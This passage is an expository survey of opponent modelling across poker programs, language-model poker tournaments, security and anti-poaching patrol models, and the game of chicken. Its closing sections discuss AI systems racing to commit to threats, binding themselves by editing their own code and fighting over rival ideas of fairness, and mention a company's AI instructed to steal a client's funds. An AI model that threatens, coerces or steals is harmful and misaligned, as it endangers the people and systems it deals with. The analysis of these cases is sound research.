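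Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because equilibrium play averages zero against every strategy. An opponent who plays rock to teach a false pattern loses nothing on average by doing so, so the player cannot safely respond to it. If the opponent had a fourth move that lost one point to everything, playing it once would give the player a point. The player could then safely play paper for one round, since the worst result would be losing that point. Poker has many moves like this, such as folding a hand that cannot lose.

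The player has to exclude winnings that came from luck when deciding how much to risk. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays the three moves at random and happens to beat rock with paper wins a point by luck, because rock was not a mistake against random play. A player who then risked that point would lose money on average to a clever opponent. Mistakes are harder to identify in poker because the cards are hidden, so a player who sees a fold often can't tell whether it was a mistake.

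*Safe Equilibrium* summarises the resulting procedure as a best response to the model within a limit on exploitability that changes during the match. In large games, even the starting strategy is only an approximate equilibrium and therefore slightly exploitable. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) adapts the guarantee to this case. Its algorithms ensure that a player who tries to exploit an opponent never does worse than the worst case of their starting strategy.

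### Checking the strategy instead of the model

In July 2026, Boning Li and Longbo Huang of Tsinghua University published the method in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, which checks each strategy's worst case before the program plays it. Their main tests used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, one private card for each player, one shared card and two betting rounds. The method works as follows:

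1. The program starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 broad types of situation, such as holding a pair and facing a raise.
2. For each action, it calculates a range that probably contains the opponent's true frequency. The ranges are wide enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the match to 5%, however often the program checks. It counts an action as a weakness only if the whole range is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
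3. It builds a model with the smallest weakness that fits the evidence. If equilibrium players raise 20% of the time and the range for this opponent is 35% to 55%, the model raises about 15 points more often than an equilibrium player would. Where the program has found no weakness, the model plays the equilibrium.
4. It computes restricted responses to this model at several levels of trust, from 0.1 to 0.9.
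5. For each one it tries, it calculates how much the most damaging possible opponent could win in the original game. Li and Huang call this figure a certificate. If it is above a set budget, 0.15 chips a hand in the main tests, the program discards the strategy and stays at a lower level of trust.
6. It plays the strategy it has accepted, without any changes, until the next check.

A wrong model can make the program choose an unprofitable strategy, but its average loss compared with equilibrium play stays within the budget. This holds even against an opponent who knows exactly what the program is doing.

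Li and Huang also measured what partial trust can achieve when the model is perfect. Against one opponent who called far too often, a trust of 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability. The trade-off was worse against other opponents. One who played close to equilibrium gave up almost nothing within the budget, and the full best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison, at 3.01 chips a hand. Against such an opponent, many actions are almost equally good, and a best response takes extreme actions for tiny gains.

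In matches of 800 hands, the program then had to learn how each of 24 opponents played. By the end it was earning 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, about 18% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge. Another program modelled opponents the same way but chose between the full best response and equilibrium play with equal probability each hand. It earned slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget.

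To test how the program handled deception, Li and Huang created an opponent that showed a large weakness and then switched to whatever play would best exploit the program's response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while a version without the budget lost 1.25. Across 36,000 hands in three games, against this and two other adaptive opponents, the average loss calculated for each hand never exceeded the certificate by more than a small allowance for rounding.

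This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's in that it allows the program to risk up to 0.15 chips on every hand, even if the opponent has given nothing away. In the worst case, the program would lose 120 chips on average over 800 hands. Its certificates stayed below half the budget in the Leduc deception tests, so it risked less than the limit there.

Requiring evidence also makes the program slow to act. Confirming that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about a thousand observations, but an 800-hand match provides 40 to 155 for each type of situation. In a separate test with 12 opponents with many small weaknesses, the program found enough evidence to act against one of them in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter. The program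 won nothing from them, because the blunders occurred in a situation too rare for it to confirm them.

The certificate requires a game small enough to solve. Leduc has only 288 distinct decision points, so the program needs about 7 seconds to compute a response and 3 milliseconds to check it. In full-sized poker, the program would have to rely on approximate checks, and Li and Huang leave that case to future work. The certificate also covers only moves that appear in the game. A company defending its network could check its plan against every attack on its list and still lose to one it hadn't listed.

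### Programs that learn to exploit

Two other programs from 2026 learn from experience how to turn an opponent's past behaviour into a counter-strategy, and neither comes with a guarantee. *StratFormer*, which appeared in April, first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learned to move towards the best response, and to move further against weaker opponents. During play, it tracks how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation.

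In Leduc, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play against 12 opponents it had not met in training. The big blind is a forced bet that serves as a unit of stakes. Most of the gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821, and without that opponent the average would have been about 0.04. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, apparently because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded. Its developers conclude that an accurate model is not enough, because the program also has to learn how to use it.

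*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a program that receives the complete record of earlier hands instead of a summary. To test whether the program used this record, the researchers hid it after training. In Leduc, the program's winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds a hand against familiar opponents, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against unfamiliar ones. About half of its winnings therefore depended on what it had seen of the opponent, and the rest came from a style that beats weak players in general. The split is approximate because the researchers had not trained the program to play well without the record.

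Murgoci and colleagues tested almost entirely against opponents with fixed habits. One switched between wild aggression and constant folding every 50 hands, regardless of what the program did. They also report that the program came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, and the StratFormer paper offers a similar result as evidence of safety. Such results are weak evidence about exploitability, because an equilibrium strategy does not look for weaknesses to punish. A program can break even against one and still lose badly to an opponent who does look for them.

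### Language models at poker

Language models can read the record of a match as text and describe their opponents in words, without special training. Researchers disagree about how well the models play. Murgoci and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that language models struggle to match dedicated poker programs. Two months later, Li and Huang cited a paper they had written with Baoxiang Wang, in which prompted language models played strongly without extra training or a program that solves the game.

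*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest tournament, which ran on Google's Kaggle platform. Ten models available in February 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The organisers divided the matches into blocks of 100 hands and showed each model the full history of the current block. They also revealed both players' private cards after every hand, which made an opponent's habits much easier to work out. To reduce the effect of luck, they had the models play each sequence of deals twice, with the seats swapped the second time. They prompted the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

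GPT-5.2 won the most, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, followed by o3 at 29.7 and Grok 4 at 27.1. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2.

A good fixed style could have produced GPT-5.2's result, so the result doesn't show that it was the best at reading its opponents. GPT-5 mini alone accounted for about two thirds of all losses, so much of the ranking reflects how efficiently each model took money from one weak player. Grok 4 came third overall although it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute much of Gemini 3 Pro's loss to its habit of folding too often before the shared cards appeared, which is a weakness against almost anyone. A better test of opponent modelling would hide the history from some players, as Murgoci and colleagues did with their program, and measure how much less they win.

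*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tried to measure opponent reading separately. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each at the same table and were scored on nine abilities. The opponent-reading score depended on whether a model played differently against different opponents, and on how specific a panel of language models judged its written remarks about them to be. Grok 4 had the highest opponent-reading score, 0.46 out of 1, and finished second in winnings. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most money but came fifth on the average of the nine scores. A specific remark about an opponent can be wrong or have no effect on the next bet, so a high score is weak evidence that a model profits from reading its opponents.

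Singla and colleagues also gave three of the models notes from earlier play. GPT-5.4 won about 115 chips more per tournament with the notes, while Kimi K2 won 109 fewer and Claude 43 fewer. With only ten pairs of tournaments for each model, all three differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Kimi may have relied too heavily on outdated notes.

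## Security patrols: how many parameters an attacker model needs

People who plan security patrols have to model attackers from far fewer observations than a poker program, which can study an opponent for a million hands. Airport police may never have seen an attack on their own terminals, and park rangers find only some of the snares that poachers set. A mistake in the model can leave a target unguarded.

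Researchers treat the problem as a security game. A defender with a few guards and many targets commits to a random schedule, which gives each target a coverage, the probability that a guard is there. The attacker watches long enough to learn the coverage of every target, but can't tell where the guards will be on a particular day. The attacker then chooses one target, and earns a reward if it is unguarded or pays a penalty if a guard is there. With coverage x, reward R and penalty P (a negative number), the attacker's expected value for a target is

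U = x × P + (1 − x) × R.

Early patrol-planning software assumed that attackers always choose the target with the highest expected value. People often don't, so researchers looked for a better description of how attackers choose.

### Two formulas for an imperfect attacker

Quantal response assumes that attackers make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. It gives the probability of an attack on target t as

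q(t) = e^(λ × U(t)) / Σ e^(λ × U)

where Σ adds up the same expression for every target. The only parameter is λ (lambda). At 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the general form but replaced expected value with a subjective utility, which is a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty:

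S = w1 × x + w2 × R + w3 × P

q(t) = e^(S(t)) / Σ e^(S)

The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games as attackers, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. An expected-value calculation would multiply payoffs by probabilities, not add them. They suggest that people may rely on simple rules instead.

The table applies both formulas to a choice between two targets, with the λ of 0.76 that earlier experiments had produced.

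| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's reward | 10 | 3 |
| Attacker's penalty | −1 | −2 |
| Expected value | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Subjective utility | −1.375 | −0.175 |
| Chance of attack, value-maximising attacker | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of attack, quantal response | 82% | 18% |
| Chance of attack, subjective utility | 23% | 77% |

A defender who trusted quantal response would worry about A, and one who trusted subjective utility would worry about B. In the subjective utility formula, ten extra percentage points of coverage offset 2.7 points of reward. If the defender moved ten points of coverage from A to B, the predicted share of attacks on A would rise from 23% to 68%. An error in the coverage weight could therefore send guards to the wrong place.

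The attacker can see the coverage, so neither formula needs the cognitive hierarchy model's steps of reasoning. The dispute that followed was about how detailed a model of the attacker should be, and whether to model the attacker at all.

### MATCH and the reply to it

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita et al., 2012) proposed MATCH, a method that uses no behavioural model. MATCH plans for an attacker who maximises expected value, but limits the defender's loss if the attacker does something else. That loss can be at most β times what the attacker loses by deviating. In the example, an attacker who chose B over A would give up 2 points of expected value, so with β set to 1, the defender's expected result at B could be at most 2 points worse than the result she plans for. If β is 0, MATCH finds the patrol with the best worst case, and if β is very large,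 it gives no protection against deviations.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the leading method of the time, which computed the defender's best response to a quantal-response attacker. People recruited online played attackers who chose among eight gates protected by three guards. With β untuned, MATCH did significantly better on 42 of 100 sets of payoffs and significantly worse on 6, with no clear difference on the other 52.

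The quantal response model described these players poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 settings. A defender who relies on such a model leaves a target almost unguarded if the model predicts few attacks there, and loses heavily if many attackers attack it. Even in the 17 settings where the test did not reject the model, the method based on it beat MATCH only three times and lost twice.

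Adjusting λ did not repair the model. To check whether a badly chosen λ was to blame, the researchers took 15 of the settings that MATCH had won, fitted a separate λ to each and ran the games again. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still did significantly better in eight settings, and the test rejected the model in all 15. Because MATCH had already won in these settings, the rerun doesn't show how well the refitted model would do in general.

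Nguyen and colleagues replied the following year with experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. They argued that the use of expected value was at fault, and compared three models' predictions with the choices people had made in Pita and colleagues' 100 settings.

| Model | Parameters | Settings where the predictions fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 1 | 8% |
| Subjective utility: coverage, reward, penalty | 3 | 51% |
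| Subjective utility with the defender's reward and penalty added | 5 | 44% |

Going from one parameter to three made a large difference, but the extra parameters don't fully explain it. Pita and colleagues had already tried making quantal response more flexible by using a new λ for every setting, and it failed each time. The subjective utility model also changed how the attacker weighs coverage against payoffs.

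The five-parameter model could copy the three-parameter one by setting its two extra weights to zero, so it should fit the ten training games at least as well. But it fitted fewer of the new settings, which suggests the same overfitting that harmed poker models with too few observations. Attackers may care what the defender stands to lose, but ten games may be too few to measure how much. The gap between 51% and 44% is only seven settings, so it is better evidence that the extra detail didn't help than that it did harm.

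The researchers then computed patrols from the three-parameter model and compared them with MATCH in 22 payoff settings, using several groups of attackers. The table counts only statistically significant differences.

| Attackers and targets | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
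| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They chose more rationally than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but were still far from perfectly rational. Patrols designed for a value-maximising attacker did worse against them than the model's patrols in all 22 settings, significantly so in 19. But the model's advantage over MATCH shrank, because the model's weights came from online workers. Nguyen and colleagues later fitted weights of −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35 to the experts, which raise the chance of an attack on A in the example above from 23% to 43%. The researchers had too little access to the experts to test patrols based on the new weights, but refitting did help in the game with 24 targets.

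These results show that a good behavioural model is useful, but they are weaker evidence against robust planning than the score of 13 to 1 suggests. When the researchers gave MATCH the same subjective utility formula and used the model to choose β, MATCH lost to the model-based patrols in only five settings and won in three. Most of the benefit came from a better description of attackers, which a robust planner could also use.

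### Attackers who come back

Poachers return month after month, so a defender can refit the model each time. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, studied repeated play with an online game about hippo poaching. Players placed snares on a map of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. Each group played five rounds over several weeks. The researchers had no data for the first round, so they used the maximin patrol, which has the best worst-case outcome. For later rounds, they fitted a model to the earlier attacks and used it to compute a patrol.

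Fitted to the first round, the three-parameter model wrongly gave coverage a positive weight on both maps, which would mean that rangers attract poachers. Players had chosen cells with low to moderate coverage and avoided the most heavily guarded ones. Kar and colleagues concluded that people do not perceive probabilities in proportion to their actual values, and added a curve with two more parameters to allow for this. With one set of fitted values, a 25% chance of meeting a ranger counts as about 14%, and a 75% chance as about 97%. Adding the curve made the weight on coverage negative.

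Even with this correction, the model led to heavy losses in the second round. On one map the defender averaged −5.26, compared with −0.18 for the maximin patrol. A version that gave each attacker their own weights did worst on both maps, although it was the original basis of PAWS, a patrol-planning system for wildlife rangers.

Kar and colleagues attribute these losses to a lack of variety in the data, which more players would not have fixed. The first patrol used only a few levels of coverage, so the data contained little information about how people would react to other levels. The fitted model still made predictions for those untested levels, and the next patrol relied on those predictions. The poker programs had a similar problem when they learned from games in which the opponent never reached certain situations.

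The attackers were also learning. Of the players who succeeded in one round, 75% attacked a similar target in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. In the researchers' own model, SHARP, a target becomes more attractive to the attacker if similar ones have paid off. SHARP applies a quarter of this adjustment after the first of five rounds and the full amount after the fourth. It averaged −0.1 in the second round on the map where the corrected model had lost 5.26, and it beat the other models throughout. A version that applied the full adjustment from the start did worse.

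SHARP has more parameters than the model Nguyen and colleagues used, so more detail can help in repeated play. The helpful detail described a change the researchers had observed in the attackers, and SHARP relied on it only gradually. Separate weights for each attacker also added detail, but each person had made too few choices to estimate those weights reliably.

### Predicting poachers in Uganda

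Real rangers can miss signs of poaching, a problem these games leave out. Wire snares are hard to see in dense grass, so a patrol that finds nothing may have walked past several. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) objected that the subjective utility model assumes rangers notice every sign of poaching, treats each period as independent of the others and takes the number of poachers as known. They developed a more elaborate model, CAPTURE. One part estimates the probability that poachers will attack each square kilometre, based on features such as animal density, distance to water, patrols and earlier attacks. The other estimates the probability that rangers will find evidence of an attack.

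*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared CAPTURE with INTERCEPT on 13 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. INTERCEPT is a group of five decision trees that vote on each square. Each tree sorts squares by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a village is within five kilometres.

In the 2015 test, INTERCEPT identified 41% of the squares where rangers found poaching, and 63% of its warnings were correct. CAPTURE identified 63% of those squares, but only 13% of its warnings were correct, because it flagged more than a third of all squares. The models were also compared on a score that rewards finding attacks and penalises indiscriminate warnings. A model that flags every square scores 1. INTERCEPT scored 5.83 in 2014 and 3.46 in 2015, while CAPTURE scored 3.52 and 1.08. CAPTURE also used patrol data from the period it was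 predicting. A version limited to earlier patrols scored 0.87 in 2015, worse than flagging every square.

Kar, Ford and colleagues conclude that a complex model can backfire when there are too few data to support it. But the simplest models did not perform best either. A single decision tree scored 1.80 in 2014, about half CAPTURE's score, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, predicted no attacks at all. The researchers compared 193 model variants and seem to have chosen the best combination of trees using results from the same years they tested it on, which would inflate INTERCEPT's measured performance.

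They then sent rangers for a month to two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where patrols had been rare and INTERCEPT predicted attacks. The rangers recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set. However, 19 of the 25 findings were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, the rangers recorded 6 signs, compared with a historical average of about 2.1 a month. The test had no control areas, and rangers who patrolled a neglected area more often would find more evidence even if the predictions were useless.

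*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports a better test in the same region. Over five months, rangers walked about 450 kilometres in 27 areas without knowing which ones the model had classed as high-risk. They made 15 snare observations in the five high-risk areas and 4 in the 22 low-risk areas. The rate per kilometre walked was more than ten times as high in the high-risk areas. All 15 observations there came from two of the five areas, so the result depends heavily on a few places. It is still much stronger evidence than the first test, because the comparison accounts for patrol effort and the rangers' expectations could not affect it.

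The model in this test used decision trees across the whole park, and added a more complex model of how poaching spreads and recurs only where rangers had patrolled every year and found the most poaching per kilometre walked. On past data, the combination worked best when the complex model covered the top 15% of the park's 22 zones by that measure. Poker programs that rely more on a model in situations they have seen more often follow the same principle.

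### Patrols that allow for a wrong model

Researchers have recently tried much more flexible models of poachers. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, to refine random noise step by step into a plausible map of snares. With past patrols as its only input, the model predicted poaching in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, with an average squared error of 23.46. That was about 4% lower than the error of 24.40 from linear regression, a much simpler method.

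This small advantage disappeared when Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, added terrain, weather and other features. They scored how well each model ranked squares by risk, where 1 is perfect. The diffusion model averaged 0.347 in Murchison Falls and 0.155 in Queen Elizabeth, while logistic regression averaged 0.367 and 0.186. More data might not help the diffusion model. Some parks have 20 years of records, but the researchers train on only the latest three because staffing, land use and the price of illegal wildlife products change so much.

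WILDFLOW, a model that starts from a linear model's prediction and learns how to correct it, did better, scoring 0.411 and 0.205. In Murchison Falls, starting from random noise instead reduced the score to about 0.37, close to that of logistic regression. Removing the part that separates poaching from its detection reduced it to about 0.30. CAPTURE also separated them, so this kind of complexity can help when the rest of the model suits the data.

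A planner can also accept that the model will be wrong and choose patrols accordingly. In *Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries*, Brown, Haskell and Tambe (2014) worked with the US Coast Guard on patrols against illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. Their method prepares for the worst of several types of attacker, each with different subjective utility weights, but they tested it only in simulation.

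*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reduces the value of patrolling a square in proportion to the model's uncertainty about it. Suppose one square has a 40% predicted chance of finding signs of poaching and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1. At the most cautious setting, their values become 0.20 and 0.27, so the second square gets priority. The researchers report an average improvement of 30%, but they scored the patrols with the same formula that penalises uncertainty, so patrols designed to maximise that score were almost certain to do at least as well on it as patrols that ignored uncertainty. The method also sends fewer patrols to places where the model has little data, which slows the collection of data there.

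*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* provides a better test of caution. Its planner assumes that poachers' true behaviour lies within a set distance of the model's forecast, and finds the randomized patrol that does best against the worst case in that range. Regret is how far a patrol falls short of the best one for the poaching that actually occurred. Compared with planning that treated the same diffusion model's forecast as exact, the cautious planner reduced average regret by 62% to 74% across real and synthetic data. Squared error and regret are different measures, but allowing for mistakes clearly mattered more here than the small gain in forecasting. Too much caution also hurt, because the worst case could then be so far from the forecast that the forecast was no longer useful.

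The real-world part of that test used only 31 samples, all from past poaching, so it could not show how poachers would react to the new patrols. Kong and colleagues note that heavier patrolling can push poaching into neighbouring squares. They planned field trials in Uganda and Nigeria in which rangers would patrol high-, medium- and low-risk areas equally without knowing which was which.

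## The game of chicken: when predicting an opponent invites threats

In a security game, the defender commits to a patrol schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. In other conflicts the adversary commits first, and an agent can lose by studying the adversary, even if everything it learns is true. The firm that paid the ransom because it foresaw that its files would otherwise be published was in this position. The game of chicken is simple enough to show where the adversary's leverage comes from.

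### Why the predictor swerves

Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and each has to swerve or drive straight. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drives straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither driver can predict the other. If B swerves half the time, A averages 2 by swerving (half of 3 plus half of 1) and also 2 by driving straight (half of 4 plus half of 0), so A has no reason to change. The same holds for B if A swerves half the time. This is the only equilibrium in which both drivers play the same way, and they crash a quarter of the time.

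With a perfect model of B, A foresees B's move, including the result of any coin B tosses, and always gives the best response. B knows this, so it expects to get 1 if it swerves, because A will drive straight, and 4 if it drives straight, because A will swerve. B therefore drives straight, and A gets 1, half of what it averaged without the model.

B needs very little intelligence to win this way. The online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar game in which one player reasons only that the other will predict its move and adjust to it. That player therefore takes the aggressive option, and the predictor gives way.

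### Three conditions for leverage

B has the advantage only if B knows about the prediction, B can commit, and A always gives the best response.

| Situation | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction, both mix evenly | 2 | 2 |
| A predicts B, and all three conditions hold | 1 | 4 |
| B does not know that A predicts it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B cannot commit and reacts to A's car | 4 | 1 |
| A copies B's move instead of giving the best response | 3 | 3 |

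If B doesn't know about the prediction, it keeps swerving half the time. A gets 4 when B swerves and 1 when B drives straight. Both drivers gain because they never crash. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. He proves that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves.

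B should drive straight even if it isn't certain that A can predict it, as long as it thinks the probability of this, s, is above 25%. In the worst case for driving straight, an A who can't predict also drives straight. B then averages 4 × s by driving straight and 1 by swerving. If B drives straight, an A who can't predict does best to swerve, and gets 1 because B thinks it might be able to predict.

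Commitment matters because if B can still change its move after A has chosen, A foresees that B will swerve at the last moment, and drives straight. If B's move is final, a perfect forecast of it by A has the same effect as a commitment by B. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that if one player always simulates the other, the simulated player in effect moves first.

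The paper also assumes that the simulator always gives the best response, and notes that this limits where its results apply. If A copies B's move instead, B gets 0 by driving straight and 3 by swerving, so B swerves. A then earns 3 instead of 1 with the same model.

### Where prediction hurts and where it helps

Rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker are zero-sum games, so they don't create this kind of leverage. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, being able to simulate the opponent never lowers the simulator's equilibrium payoff. A threat requires an outcome that both sides want to avoid, such as the crash in chicken, and a zero-sum game has none.

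The damage in chicken also depends on what would have happened without prediction. A driver who would have swerved anyway loses nothing by predicting. But Kovařík and colleagues describe another game, with a single equilibrium, in which one of B's moves is better for B whatever A does. A can count on that move, so A gets 2 and B gets 1. If a small subsidy for simulating B leads A to always do so, B switches to its other move. A's best response then gives A only 1, plus the subsidy, and gives B 2.

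The political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), examined the 78 games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including chicken, a player's omniscience leads to an inferior outcome for that player and the best outcome for the opponent, if the opponent knows about it. Brams argued that the omniscient player can avoid the inferior outcome if the rules let both sides keep moving after their first choice. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the player cannot avoid it in games where each side chooses only once.

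Prediction can also help both sides when it encourages a commitment that the predictor wants. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company share a $50,000 profit, but the company might have told it to steal everything. With no way to check, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI's code in a sandbox, there is an equilibrium in which the AI cooperates 93% of the time and she gains $16,250 on average.

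### Schelling's case for ignorance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people facing a threat do not always benefit from complete information, good communications or control over their own actions. In bargaining, someone who can't back down may force the other side to back down.

He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees the bet and can't undo it has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

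The seller would have been better off if the buyer had known that the seller couldn't learn of the bet. Schelling tested a version of this with a map exercise in which two people who have landed in different places have to meet but dislike walking. One knew both locations, the other knew only their own, and each knew what the other knew. Nearly all the informed players walked the whole way, and most of the uninformed ones stayed where they were. Someone whose radio can send but not receive has an even stronger bargaining position, because they can announce where they will wait and can't hear any counteroffer.

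In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a condemned man and has no reason to torture him until the man's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo then demands that she sleep with him and threatens to torture her brother if she refuses. Schelling points out that the threat became useful to Angelo only when she identified herself and he could communicate it to her.

Ignorance protects people from a threat only if the person making it knows they are ignorant. Otherwise that person may make the threat, get no response and feel bound to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to look impassive, so that the crowd can see its threats are not getting through.

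People do not find this strategy obvious. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) describes a bargaining experiment in which one player demanded a share of a sum and the other then responded. In games of this kind, both players get nothing if their claims together exceed the total. A responder who sees a demand for 90% does best to take the remaining 10%, so the first player can safely ask for a lot. Responders could commit in advance not to look at the demand, and the published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010), reports that they learned to do so only after a long time.

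### Commitment races

Schelling also considered a sale in which buyer and seller can each bind themselves by post. A signed letter binds its sender at once, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, their positions are incompatible and there is no sale.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems could repeat this mistake on a much larger scale. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore whether someone created their situation through malice. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect it to work, and give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

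"First" here refers to each agent's own order of learning about the others, not to clock time. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. If it thinks about its opponent early, it may discover a commitment and feel compelled to yield, even if the opponent is a hostile superintelligence that exists only in the agent's reasoning. It can avoid this by committing early, but then it commits without knowing what it is dealing with. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, even though all of them would benefit from waiting and learning more.

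In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each decide to resist and punish bullying. Years later they meet and go to war because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received.

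Suppose two systems must divide 10 units of energy, but the second can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for the first system and 3.33 for the second. If the first system insists on 6.67 and the second on 5, each believing it is asking only for what is fair, their claims add up to 11.67.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AI systems. An AI system could bind itself by editing its own code, might have less to fear from retaliation and might care less about its reputation. He says that he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one. His argument applies most clearly to agents that always yield when yielding is in their interest, and AI systems might not be built that way.

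### Policies for answering threats

An agent can try to escape the race by choosing a policy before it looks at its opponent. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Discovering that B has committed to driving straight then gives A no new reason to swerve. Whether A should swerve depends on the opponents it expected to meet.

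The next table compares four policies for A. An adaptable opponent knows A's policy and responds to it, while a bound opponent has already committed to driving straight. Under the second policy, A swerves if it predicts that B will swerve, and swerves slightly less than 75% of the time if it predicts that B will drive straight. B would average just under 3 by driving straight, so B prefers to swerve and get 3.

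| A's policy | A's payoff against an adaptable opponent | A's payoff against a bound opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the best response | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse some of the time, as described above | 3 | about 0.75 |
| Copy B's move | 3 | 0 |
| Always drive straight | 4 | 0 |

Refusing some of the time beats always giving the best response if more than about 11% of opponents are adaptable. Copying beats it only if more than 33% are, because copying yields nothing against a bound opponent. Refusing some of the time therefore gives up little when it fails, and it still removes the reason to threaten.

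However, if A expects more than about 43% of its opponents to be adaptable, driving straight regardless has the highest expected payoff of the four policies. Two updateless agents that both start with this belief will crash and get 0. They could avoid this if each realised that the other was reasoning the same way, but agents with different designs may not be able to count on that. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so it can be a way to enter the race as well as to leave it.

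A narrower policy is to neither make threats nor reward them. Two drivers who follow it and agree that swerving together is fair get 3 each. If they disagree about what is fair, they have the same problem as the two AI systems. Partial refusal reduces the loss from that disagreement. The second system believes that the first deserves 5 units, so it can accept a demand for 6.67 slightly less than 75% of the time. The first system then averages just under 5 and gains nothing by asking for more. If the second system demands 5 instead, the first can accept slightly less than two thirds of the time, so the second averages just under 3.33.

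Between a quarter and a third of these deals would fail, compared with all of them if both sides refused outright. An aggressive agent could also use the same method to punish others until they adopted its idea of fairness. The policy doesn't determine which of the two should give way.

### Agents that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a known, simple program for a different game that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it. A version for chicken would swerve for an exact copy and drive straight against anything else. Two copies get 3 each, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program, because that program would get at most 1. But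 two players who wrote the same rule in slightly different code would crash.

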